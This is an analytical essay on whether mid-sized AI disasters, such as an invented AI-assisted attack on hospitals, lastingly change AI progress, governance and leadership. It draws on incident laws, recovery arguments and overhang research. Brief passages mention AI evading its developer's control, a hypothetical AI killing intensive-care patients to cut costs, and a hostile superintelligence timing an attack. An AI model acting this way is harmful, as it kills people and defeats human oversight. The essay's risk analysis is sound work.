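# Do mid-sized AI disasters permanently change the course of AI development?

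## What a mid-sized AI disaster is and what a permanent change would be

A mid-sized AI disaster is an event in which AI is the main cause of harm ranging from dozens of deaths or about a billion dollars in damage to a national or regional catastrophe. It does not end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Hearings, lawsuits and emergency rules are fairly easy to foresee after such an event, but the effects ten or fifty years later are much harder to predict. Some writers expect AI development to return to its earlier path once the alarm has passed. Others expect a lasting effect, whether good or bad, and still others think the outcome depends almost entirely on when the disaster happens. The answer affects how much effort these disasters deserve compared with existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential.

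Suppose that a criminal gang uses an AI system to find weaknesses in the software that runs a country's hospitals, then launches an attack that shuts most of the hospitals for three weeks. Several hundred patients die because treatment comes too late, and the damage reaches several billion dollars. The scenario is invented, but specialists take this type of threat seriously. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, ranks AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure among the gravest dangers from advanced systems, and says such an attack could bring down an electricity grid within hours. After the hospital attack, ministers promise new rules, hospitals switch off their AI tools and the company behind the system loses customers. Would AI be any different ten years later than if the attack had never happened?

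### From incident to existential catastrophe

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, proposes four terms, in order of severity. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to harm, and near misses count as hazards. An AI incident involves actual harm, which can be as limited as a breach of copyright. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious injury, or comparably grave damage to infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. The paper sets no death toll for a disaster, so the same attack could be a disaster in a small country with three hospitals and only a serious incident in a large one.

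European law sets its thresholds at the lower end of the scale. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a malfunction that leads to a single death is a "serious incident", and the amendments that entered into force in July 2026 did not change that definition. *Article 73* gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and two if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

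California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, provides a numerical threshold for the bottom of the mid-sized range. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

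An early version of New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold than California's, covering events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's figures and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. That exclusion is sensible for any definition of an AI disaster, since otherwise an ordinary drop in technology stocks would qualify. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

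A large enough event meets the two statutes' definition of catastrophic risk only if the model also gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Even with hundreds dead, the hospital attack might meet none of these three conditions if the gang steered the AI throughout. It would still be a mid-sized AI disaster if the gang could not have done anything similar without the AI. The statutes also require the harm to come from a single incident, so a year of small AI-run frauds that together cost $2 billion would miss the American threshold. Perset and Aranda, by contrast, allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one.

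Past accidents and attacks that did not involve AI illustrate the range. Ortega cites the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory, which killed 68 people; the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583; and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed around 3,000. An AI-caused event on any of these scales would be a mid-sized disaster. Covid-19, which killed more than 7 million people, is outside the range because it struck the whole world.

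| Level | What places an event there | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Any actual harm | A hiring system unlawfully rejects older applicants |
| Serious incident | One death, or comparably grave harm | A patient dies after a faulty AI diagnosis |
| Mid-sized AI disaster | Dozens of deaths or about $1 billion, up to a national or regional catastrophe | The hospital attack |
| Global catastrophe | Severe harm across much of the world, which civilisation survives | An engineered pandemic that kills tens of millions |
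| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of long-run potential | A pandemic with no survivors |

The line between the bottom two rows of the table depends on what happens afterwards as much as on the death toll. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) separates extinction from catastrophes that some people survive. Survivors might rebuild agriculture and industry, remain in a diminished state, or die out later. The philosopher Nick Beckstead draws a similar boundary between "level 1" and "level 2" events. Mid-sized disasters fall well below this boundary, but they vary so much in size that evidence about one that kills sixty people may be a poor guide to one that kills a hundred thousand.

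### What could change

An AI disaster could alter four things, which together make up the trajectory of AI:

- the speed of progress, for instance how fast the abilities of the best models grow;
- the technical direction, such as whether developers build autonomous agents or tools that wait for approval at each step;
- governance, which includes laws, regulators, courts and the companies' own safety rules;
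- leadership, meaning which companies and countries build the most capable systems.

These four can change separately. SB 53 and the RAISE Act changed governance by requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but neither law limits the size of the models anyone may train, so they could have almost no effect on speed. The four can also change in awkward combinations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to only about five to eight companies. If the hospital attack led a government to impose a costly licence on such firms, the licence might slow them and help a foreign rival, or it might keep out smaller competitors and protect the leading firms. The claim that a disaster changed AI is too vague to test unless it specifies which of the four changed.

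A change in any of them need not change the long-run outcome for civilisation. Baum and colleagues define civilisation's long-term trajectory as its path over the entire future period in which it could continue to exist, which may be millions of years. On that scale, a two-year delay in AI could make no noticeable difference, because people would get the same systems slightly later and go on to build much the same world. A modest change in governance could matter a great deal, however, if it came shortly before lock-in, a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Evidence that a disaster altered AI policy for thirty years therefore does not show whether it altered the long-run outcome. Baum and colleagues allow that present actions may make no difference to the long-term path, or none that anyone understands well enough to act on. They note that this would be a reason to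 concentrate on people's welfare in the near term.

### A dip, a lower level or slower growth

The word "permanent" is also ambiguous. Baum and colleagues point out that a continuing status quo can mean that civilisation stays in the same state or that its trends continue, and the same distinction applies to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that one measure of AI progress, the computing power used in the largest training run, triples every year. After the hospital attack, developers postpone projects and the measure falls 20% below the path it would otherwise have followed.

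The dip may then fade, as developers catch up and growth runs slightly faster than normal until the gap closes. This is mean reversion, the return of a quantity to its earlier trend after a shock. Alternatively, the level may shift permanently. The measure goes straight back to tripling every year but never grows faster than that, so it stays 20% below its old path. Growth can therefore be back to normal even though the loss is permanent. Finally, the growth rate itself may change, which widens the gap every year.

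A gap that fades at a constant rate follows a short formula:

d(t) = d(0) × r^t

Here d(0) is the gap just after the shock, d(t) is the gap t years later, and r is the fraction of the gap that survives from one year to the next. The higher r is, the greater the effect's persistence, meaning how long it lasts. With a 20% shortfall and r = 0.8, the gap is 16% after one year, 12.8% after two and about 2% after ten. Its half-life, the time it takes to shrink by half, is ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1 years. With r = 1 the gap never closes. With r = 0.97 the half-life is nearly 23 years, and the 20% shortfall is still about 15% after a decade. That effect is mathematically temporary, but it is effectively permanent for anyone concerned with the next ten years of AI.

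Now suppose the attack causes no initial drop but lowers yearly growth from 3 times to 2.5 times. After one year, the measure is at 2.5/3, or about 83%, of the old trend. The losses compound, so after five years it is at about 40%.

| Years after the shock | Fading dip, r = 0.8 | Permanent shift in level, r = 1 | Yearly growth of 2.5 times instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% of trend | 80% | 100% |
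| 1 | 84% | 80% | 83% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| 5 | 93% | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | 98% | 80% | 16% |

Percentages can make these losses look larger than they are. Something that triples every year was 20% lower ten or eleven weeks ago, so a permanent 20% shortfall is a permanent delay of that length. The slower growth rate adds about two months of delay each year, or ten months after five years. Whether delays of that size matter is a separate question from whether they are permanent.

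In the first year after the attack, growth is 3.15 times if the gap closes at r = 0.8 and 3 times if it never closes. Ordinary variation from year to year can easily hide that difference, so a few yearly figures will usually fit a slow return about as well as no return. Failing to detect recovery is therefore weak evidence that none is under way.

The formula works best for speed. With some care, it also works for leadership, which could be measured by a company's market share, and for technical direction, which could be measured by the share of new systems that use a given method. It fits laws less well because a statute is either in force or it isn't, though enforcement can weaken while the text stays the same. For a large group of laws, half-life can mean the time it takes legislators to repeal or severely weaken half of them.

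### What would have happened anyway

A change that follows a disaster can last for a century even if the disaster did nothing to cause it. Contingency is how far an outcome depended on the event, rather than being something that would have happened anyway. For the hospital attack, the right comparison is between the world after the attack and the world as it would have been at the same date without it. Comparing the world after the attack with the day before it would wrongly attribute to the attack changes that were already underway.

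It would be easy to make that mistake with the EU's timetable. Under the amended AI Act, the main duties for a large class of high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If the hospital attack came in October 2027, strict new rules would take effect within weeks and look like a response, even though legislators had fixed the date more than a year earlier. Rules would not necessarily get stricter without a disaster, either. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the high-risk duties as the most consequential of the 2026 amendments. A disaster that stopped a further postponement would affect governance, but the effect would be hard to see because the law would stay the same.

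Similar caution applies to laws in American states. Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in July 2026, which its legislature modelled largely on those of California and New York, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with such laws. California's legislature justified SB 53 by citing an expert report, testimony at hearings and what future systems might do, and it named no disaster in its findings. If a fourth state passed a similar law after the hospital attack, the existing movement towards such laws would explain much of that decision.

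A change can be partly contingent on an attack. If a licensing law had a 70% chance of passing by 2030 without the attack and a 95% chance with it, the attack should be credited with the 25 percentage points it added, not with the whole law. If an attack brings a law forward from 2032 to 2028, its effect is four extra years of that law, since the same law would have been in force from 2032 anyway. In a slowdown, if investors were already cutting back when the attack came, part of the 20% shortfall would have happened regardless.

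Those four extra years could still have a lasting effect if, for example, they determined which companies survived or which safety methods engineers learned. Later outcomes would then depend on the earlier event even though its direct effect had ended. Social scientists call this path dependence.

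## The view that AI development would return to its earlier path

On this view, companies and governments would react to the hospital attack for a year or two, and then AI would develop roughly as it would have without the attack. Two independent arguments support this view. The first concerns humanity's ability to recover from catastrophes in general, over centuries or longer, and the second concerns the AI industry over the next few years or decades.

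### Recovery from anything short of extinction

The long-run argument is older than the current AI boom. Nick Beckstead stated it in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), although he does not accept it. Its first premise is that the value of the very long-term future outweighs all other moral considerations. Its second is that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, with its long-term prospects more or less unchanged. Together they imply that preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing any smaller catastrophe. Beckstead associates the view with the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and with some effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. Luke Muehlhauser,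 a former head of MIRI, argued that AI may be the most urgent existential risk partly because it is likelier than other dangers to kill everyone, rather than cause a "merely billions dead catastrophe". He expected enough people to survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus, for instance in bunkers stocked with food and medicine.

Besides surviving, people would have to rebuild something like the civilisation they had lost, which is more likely if technological progress is close to inevitable. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were bound to appear once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact with one another for much of history, yet in Christian's view they developed along similar lines at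 different speeds. He added that many historians distrust claims of this kind.

If humanity would recover from hundreds of millions of deaths, it would surely recover from the several hundred in the hospital attack. Even Beckstead, who isn't certain that humanity would fully recover from the larger catastrophes, considers it significantly more likely than not.

The argument is weaker when it infers that repairing the damage would restore the same prospects as before. The hospitals could reopen within a month, and a licensing law passed after the attack could still shape AI until lock-in. Ruling that out requires an argument about AI itself.

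### Demand and replacement

AI development might return to its earlier path after a disaster because the reasons for using AI would remain. An insurer that processes claims with AI would still save money by doing so, and an army would still fear an enemy with better AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the boldest version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*, claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there.

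The main evidence for this view is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. If technologies appear soon after they become possible, the loss of one inventor or company makes little difference.

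Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have held back some technologies, but think this was possible because substitutes existed. A country can do without nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity, but nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, so several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They think advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons. They concede that human cloning is an exception, but note that its competitive benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive, so countries have lost very little so far by abstaining. They conclude that laws can only delay a technology with large and immediate advantages.

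Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, a disaster could still matter. Their theory allows for a ten-year delay, which would be a very large effect on speed. Simultaneous invention is also weak evidence about governance, and the nuclear example partly counts against them, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and many more could have built them. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can advance some technologies ahead of others, which would change technical direction. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together.

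Incentives explain why some developers would want to continue. The replacement argument adds that if some continue, it hardly matters whether others stop. If the US government halts work at the leading American developer after the hospital attack, customers and engineers can move to its competitors. If all the American companies have to stop, a foreign one can take the lead. Each developer can foresee this, which gives it a reason not to stop voluntarily. According to a post quoted in TheWrap, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but race to get there first because they believe no one else will act responsibly.

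The economist Li Gan has modelled how fast a follower could take over. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower has two sources of progress:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so this spread closes nearly 11% of the gap each month. A rival six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress this way. Once the leader halts, the rival has less and less to copy, so it needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Either way, the leader loses its position, but the halt holds back the best available AI for a year at most. These figures illustrate a scenario, and several inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

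Followers may also need far fewer resources than the leader did. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how one averages the data. Its rough forecast for the following year is a factor of 20. At that rate, and with chip prices unchanged, a training run that cost the leader $1 billion would cost a follower $50 million a year later.

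Companies are easiest to replace when many others are ready to step in, and there are few at the frontier. California's law covers about five to eight companies by the estimate mentioned earlier, and they depend on a small number of chip makers. In an interview that Tom Reed summarises, the guest suggests that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, as the United States and China would in a pause.

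Some people inside the industry want such coordination. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international agreement. Someone who races only because others are racing may welcome a rule that binds everyone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule short of a ban, under which companies would wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research.

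Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, grants that a narrow chip supply might make AI easier to control, just as nuclear weapons were easier to control because not every country could mine uranium. But in a passage quoted in the discussion of Soares (2022), *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he points out that nuclear bombs did not generate large profits. A small group of companies and governments could slow AI, but they would give up a great deal of money by doing so. The small number of developers therefore shows that a lasting slowdown is feasible, but it is much weaker evidence that a disaster would cause one.

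### Catching up after a pause

If all the leading developers stopped at once, nobody would be left to replace them, but progress might still catch up afterwards. During the pause, manufacturers would keep making better chips and researchers would keep having ideas. Once the pause ended, developers could use both to advance faster than before until they were back on trend. People in the field call this stored potential an "overhang".

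A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes it possible to put numbers on the effect. In its scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. A lab that starts a year late can therefore follow its original path, one year behind, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it goes back to using half, it gains ground. It follows from Gan's equations that a one-year pause at the start would delay a milestone originally due after T months by

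delay = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−T/12)) months

A milestone due after six months would come about nine months late, and one due after 18 months only about five months late. The delay is shorter for later milestones, which is mean reversion in the speed of progress. This result depends on computing power growing throughout the pause as fast as it would have without one.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity is not ready to create superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all humans. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he also warns that a moratorium could let computing power accumulate and leave many developers just below the permitted limit, ready to race once the moratorium ends.

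History offers little support for such rapid catch-up. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a ban, stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and progress later sped up and returned to its trend. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly rose between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other uses, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Drivers began setting records in jet-powered cars in 1963, and the record rose rapidly for two years, but it stalled again just short of the old trendline. In the discussion of the post on LessWrong, Heninger added that the US navy seems to show something similar between the world wars, and perhaps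 the Italian navy does too, but the navies of the other great powers do not.

Heninger offers several explanations. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and students choosing a career lose interest in a blocked technology, and the students are harder to win back. Demand for the technology's inputs can also fall. Record-breaking cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major part of the market for advanced chips, so a long pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips too.

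One reply on AI Impacts is that AI may differ from most technologies because computing power could be its main bottleneck, and computing power will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. But the supply of chips after a pause would depend on how long it lasted. The largest data centres take years to build and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Builders would probably finish most projects under way, so chips would pile up during a one-year pause. After four years without new orders, there could be far fewer chips than Gan's scenario assumes.

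Ideas might not accumulate during a slowdown either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that many apparent improvements in algorithms deliver large gains only as computing power grows. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task AI can complete. A disaster that cut investment in chips could therefore have a lasting effect on the speed of AI development, even without any bans.

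AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* leaves open whether a lab that stopped large training runs and later resumed them would merely return to its old growth rate or catch up to where it would have been without the stop. Partial catch-up seems likely after a short pause that doesn't disrupt chip production, but the case for it is much weaker after a pause of several years.

### Drawing the wrong lesson, or none

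People may also misunderstand the disaster, or draw a lesson from it that favours more AI. In 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development published a framework for judging whether a warning shot would lead to effective action against superintelligence. It has eight criteria:

- likely: the event could plausibly happen;
- timely: it comes while people can still prevent something worse;
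- visceral: it makes a strong impression;
- sudden: the harm arrives quickly, before people can get used to it;
- unexpected: it surprises the people whose minds it needs to change;
- attributed to AI: people believe that AI was responsible, whether or not it was;
- producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development;
- response available: somebody has a suitable policy ready.

The framework's authors applied the first seven to several possible events, since the last depends little on the type of event.

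| Event | In its favour as a warning | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused pandemic | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; likely to increase demand for AI in medicine |
| AI in military command | Already under way | Secret and gradual; commanders see the benefits |
| Armed robots used against people | Disturbing images | People get used to them; blame may fall on the police or the manufacturer |
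| Far better drone software | Could alarm military leaders | May lead to more military spending on AI |
| AI cyberattack on infrastructure | Disrupts daily life; AI's role may be easy to detect | Few people would be surprised; money may go to AI for defence |

A pandemic is many people's first idea of a warning shot, but it would be very difficult to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. After an AI-assisted pandemic, they would have to establish both where the pathogen came from and that AI had significantly helped its maker, which might not be evident from the pathogen itself. The AI company's records might show this, but only if the company had kept the relevant conversations, could link them to the outbreak and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could spread the work across several accounts and models, or avoid company-hosted models altogether.

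Even proof of AI's role in the pandemic might not produce a backlash. Doctors and scientists would probably be using AI to fight the same pandemic, and governments would have reason to adopt more of it to prepare for the next one. Governments could also be too busy with the pandemic to regulate AI, while developers carried on almost as before. The hospital attack would be easier to trace, but by the framework's reasoning, hospitals would most likely respond by buying AI systems to defend themselves.

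However, that outcome would not return AI development to its earlier path. A rush into defensive AI could raise spending, speed up progress and shift technical direction towards security. The framework, whose authors want restraint, is a test of whether a disaster would lead to it. An event could therefore fail to cause a backlash and still change the trajectory of AI considerably in the opposite direction.

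*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason to expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. It argues that a hostile superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so a disaster that humanity survives will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI's help, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could argue that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

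According to the supplement, developers might also learn little technically from a disaster. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and change the design. When an AI system misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

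The public might not agree on what had happened. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines that an AI system kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. News of the deaths comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on a different explanation.

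Soares, MIRI's president, bases his doubts about governments on Covid. In 2021 he advised effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. His test was whether the world would ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Soares thought a ban should be far easier to achieve than restraints on AI, because the research has few supporters and often depends on public money, while AI has enormous commercial backing and its dangers are more abstract. He said campaigners had nevertheless achieved "approximately nothing" by 2022.

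Commenters on his post pointed to stronger responses, such as the response to the attacks of 11 September, the effort to fix the Y2K computer bug before it did any damage, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. A government can also fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so Covid is limited evidence about AI. One of Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these.

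The outcome of the test looks slightly different now. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement notes that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding gain-of-function research, although there was little or no global coordination. This response was slow and incomplete, and it would not have been visible in 2022.

People who expect a weak response to an AI disaster disagree about whether a strong one would be better. Barnett and colleagues would be glad to see AI development continue after a disaster because they think full automation is desirable. Elmore, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop frontier development now, partly because waiting for a disaster may achieve nothing. Elmore argues that people will recognise a warning only if campaigners have already explained what it would mean. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement draws a similar lesson from the Iraq war.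 American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September to do so, although that government was largely unconnected to the attacks. It suggests that politicians who had prepared in the same way might turn a minor AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives a more hopeful account of what an incident could do, arguing that it may become politically possible to discuss pauses and mandatory oversight only after one.

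## The view that a disaster would have lasting effects, harmful or helpful

Beckstead set out the recovery argument to reject its conclusion, because he thinks the chance of an incomplete recovery is too large to ignore. Other writers expect a smaller disaster to do lasting good by frightening governments into controlling AI before it causes something worse. Both positions imply that the hospital attack could still have effects long after the hospitals reopened.

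### Catastrophes without a full recovery

In his GiveWell essay, Beckstead defines a level 1 event as a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic. A level 2 event is one that causes human extinction. His argument has three premises:

- level 1 events are much more likely than level 2 events, with the possible exception of those caused by AI;
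- civilisation would probably recover from a level 1 event, but it might not recover fully;
- nobody understands the causes of progress well enough to rule out that failure.

He concludes that people who care only about humanity's long-run potential should still try to prevent both.

In an invented example, a level 1 event has a 10% chance of happening this century, and civilisation has a 5% chance of never fully recovering from one. The risk to the long-run future is then 0.5%, the same as from a level 2 event with a 0.5% chance of happening. Beckstead gives no such figures and says only that the two risks are roughly comparable. The comparison depends heavily on the chance of an incomplete recovery. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 5%, the level 1 risk falls to a fiftieth of the level 2 risk.

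Beckstead argues that a recovery could be incomplete because recent progress has been so unusual. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told him that the Industrial Revolution needed a particular scientific culture, which prized experiments and questioned authority. Without it, in Mokyr's view, no country would ever have developed computers or antibiotics. David Christian thinks industrialisation was much closer to inevitable. Since experts disagree, Beckstead doubts anyone can be confident that progress would resume.

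A level 1 event also has almost no precedent in the modern world. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, but it struck in the fourteenth century, before there was rapid progress to interrupt. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed about 5% or less. Beckstead compares humanity to someone growing a redwood from a sapling who knows little about trees. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, it might survive, but its owner could not be sure that it would still grow into a giant.

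He suggests several ways a level 1 event could do permanent damage. Scientists pass on many of their skills in person, and the best research institutions are in a fairly small number of places. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could stall science for decades. During that time another catastrophe might strike, or people might use up the fossil fuels they needed to rebuild. An authoritarian government might also take power and later use advanced technology to keep it.

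A disaster could also have lasting effects even if science kept advancing. It might help authoritarian states gain ground against open societies, make war between states common again, or lead people to make worse decisions about dangerous technologies. Beckstead thinks a superintelligence with harmful goals would be a greater danger if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian government in a violent world.

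He thinks AI may be an exception because an AI system might be about as likely to cause extinction as to cause a lesser global catastrophe, though he considers people misusing AI to be arguably the more likely danger. Carl Shulman, who also studies catastrophic risks, added in the comments that if AI killed everyone, technological civilisation might continue without humans, perhaps in a form of much lower value. The exception is about how much of the risk comes from extinction, so it is not a reason to think that smaller AI disasters would be harmless in the long run.

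### Applying the argument to smaller disasters

The hospital attack is far below level 1, which weakens the argument considerably. Beckstead's doubts rest on the lack of comparable events, but many accidents, attacks and epidemics have killed between dozens and thousands of people, and science and economic growth continued after them. For disasters of this size, what happened after earlier ones is better evidence than general uncertainty about the effects of disasters.

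Some of Beckstead's mechanisms also weaken when fewer people die, but others may not. The hospital attack would kill too few scientists to stall research, but it could still start a war or strengthen an authoritarian government, because those effects depend more on how governments respond than on the number of deaths. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 killed two people and set off a war that killed at least 15 million. Colin Rust, a reader of the GiveWell essay, commented that this war arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. But most assassinations do not start wars, and Europe might have gone to war anyway. The case shows that a small event can have enormous consequences, but not that this is at all likely.

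In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik argues that most large catastrophes would make war more likely, and that war would push governments to develop AI faster, take more risks with it and be less willing to cooperate with their rivals. He points to nuclear weapons, which countries have generally developed because of international conflicts. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people during the Second World War, and Pakistan began its nuclear programme after its 1971 war with India.

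Tomasik also suspects that technology is more inevitable than democracy, because military competition forces states to keep up technically but not to become more democratic. If he is right, a disaster that led to conflict could permanently damage governance while leaving the speed of AI progress unchanged or increasing it. However, he wrote about catastrophes far larger than the hospital attack, and he regards his conclusions as tentative.

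The historical record covers many disasters of this size, but very few caused by a technology improving as quickly as AI. It is therefore a better guide to whether society would recover than to whether AI would develop in the same way afterwards.

### Harm that accumulates

A series of AI disasters might change civilisation's long-run course even if no single one is large enough to do so. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis. In this hypothesis, smaller AI harms interact and gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. In the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligence abruptly causes extinction or permanent ruin.

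Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust the news turn on one another. Governments are too busy with unrest at home to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blackout triggers the collapse, but a society without these existing problems might suffer only temporary damage from it.

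Whether harms accumulate in this way depends on how fast society recovers between them. Suppose that one AI disaster a year takes 2 points off some measure of society's resilience, which starts at 100, and that a fraction r of each loss survives from one year to the next. The total loss then approaches

total loss = 2 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.8, the loss levels off at 10 points, which society could probably bear. With r = 0.97, it approaches 67 points. With r = 1, it grows by 2 points every year until nothing is left. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out what worries Kasirzadeh most, which is that society loses its ability to correct itself as it weakens. In the formula, r would then rise with each disaster. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on some damage lasting to begin with, and would be wrong about a society that recovered fully from each disaster before the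 next one came.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as happened with Covid-19. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Economies recovered from the pandemic's disruption, and international connections also helped countries share vaccines. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to test and refine her hypothesis, for example with simulations. It describes a possible route from mid-sized disasters to an existential catastrophe, but there is little evidence so far about how likely that route is.

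### A disaster as a warning

The case for lasting good also depends on how governments react. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, argues that an AI disaster would provoke a much stronger reaction than Covid did. People tend to see a pandemic as a natural event, but an AI disaster would give them a company to blame. The post's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no confirmed deaths but, in its author's view, led to rules that made new American plants uneconomic. The author expects that AI research would nearly shut down if the public could clearly blame an AI laboratory for millions of deaths.

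The author expects an unwise reaction, like the American response to the attacks of 11 September, with some useless security measures and perhaps a war against the wrong country, but also large new agencies and budgets. The author also thinks such a disaster is unlikely, because a hostile AI system that could kill millions could probably kill everyone.

Some readers of the post had doubts. One returned to the problem of attribution, imagining a nuclear explosion that experts might blame on an AI system, terrorists or a mistake. Another noted that nuclear regulation did little to restrain nuclear weapons, and that a government might similarly stop the public from buying powerful chips while continuing its own AI projects. Others expected research to move abroad or into secret projects, which is a version of the replacement argument.

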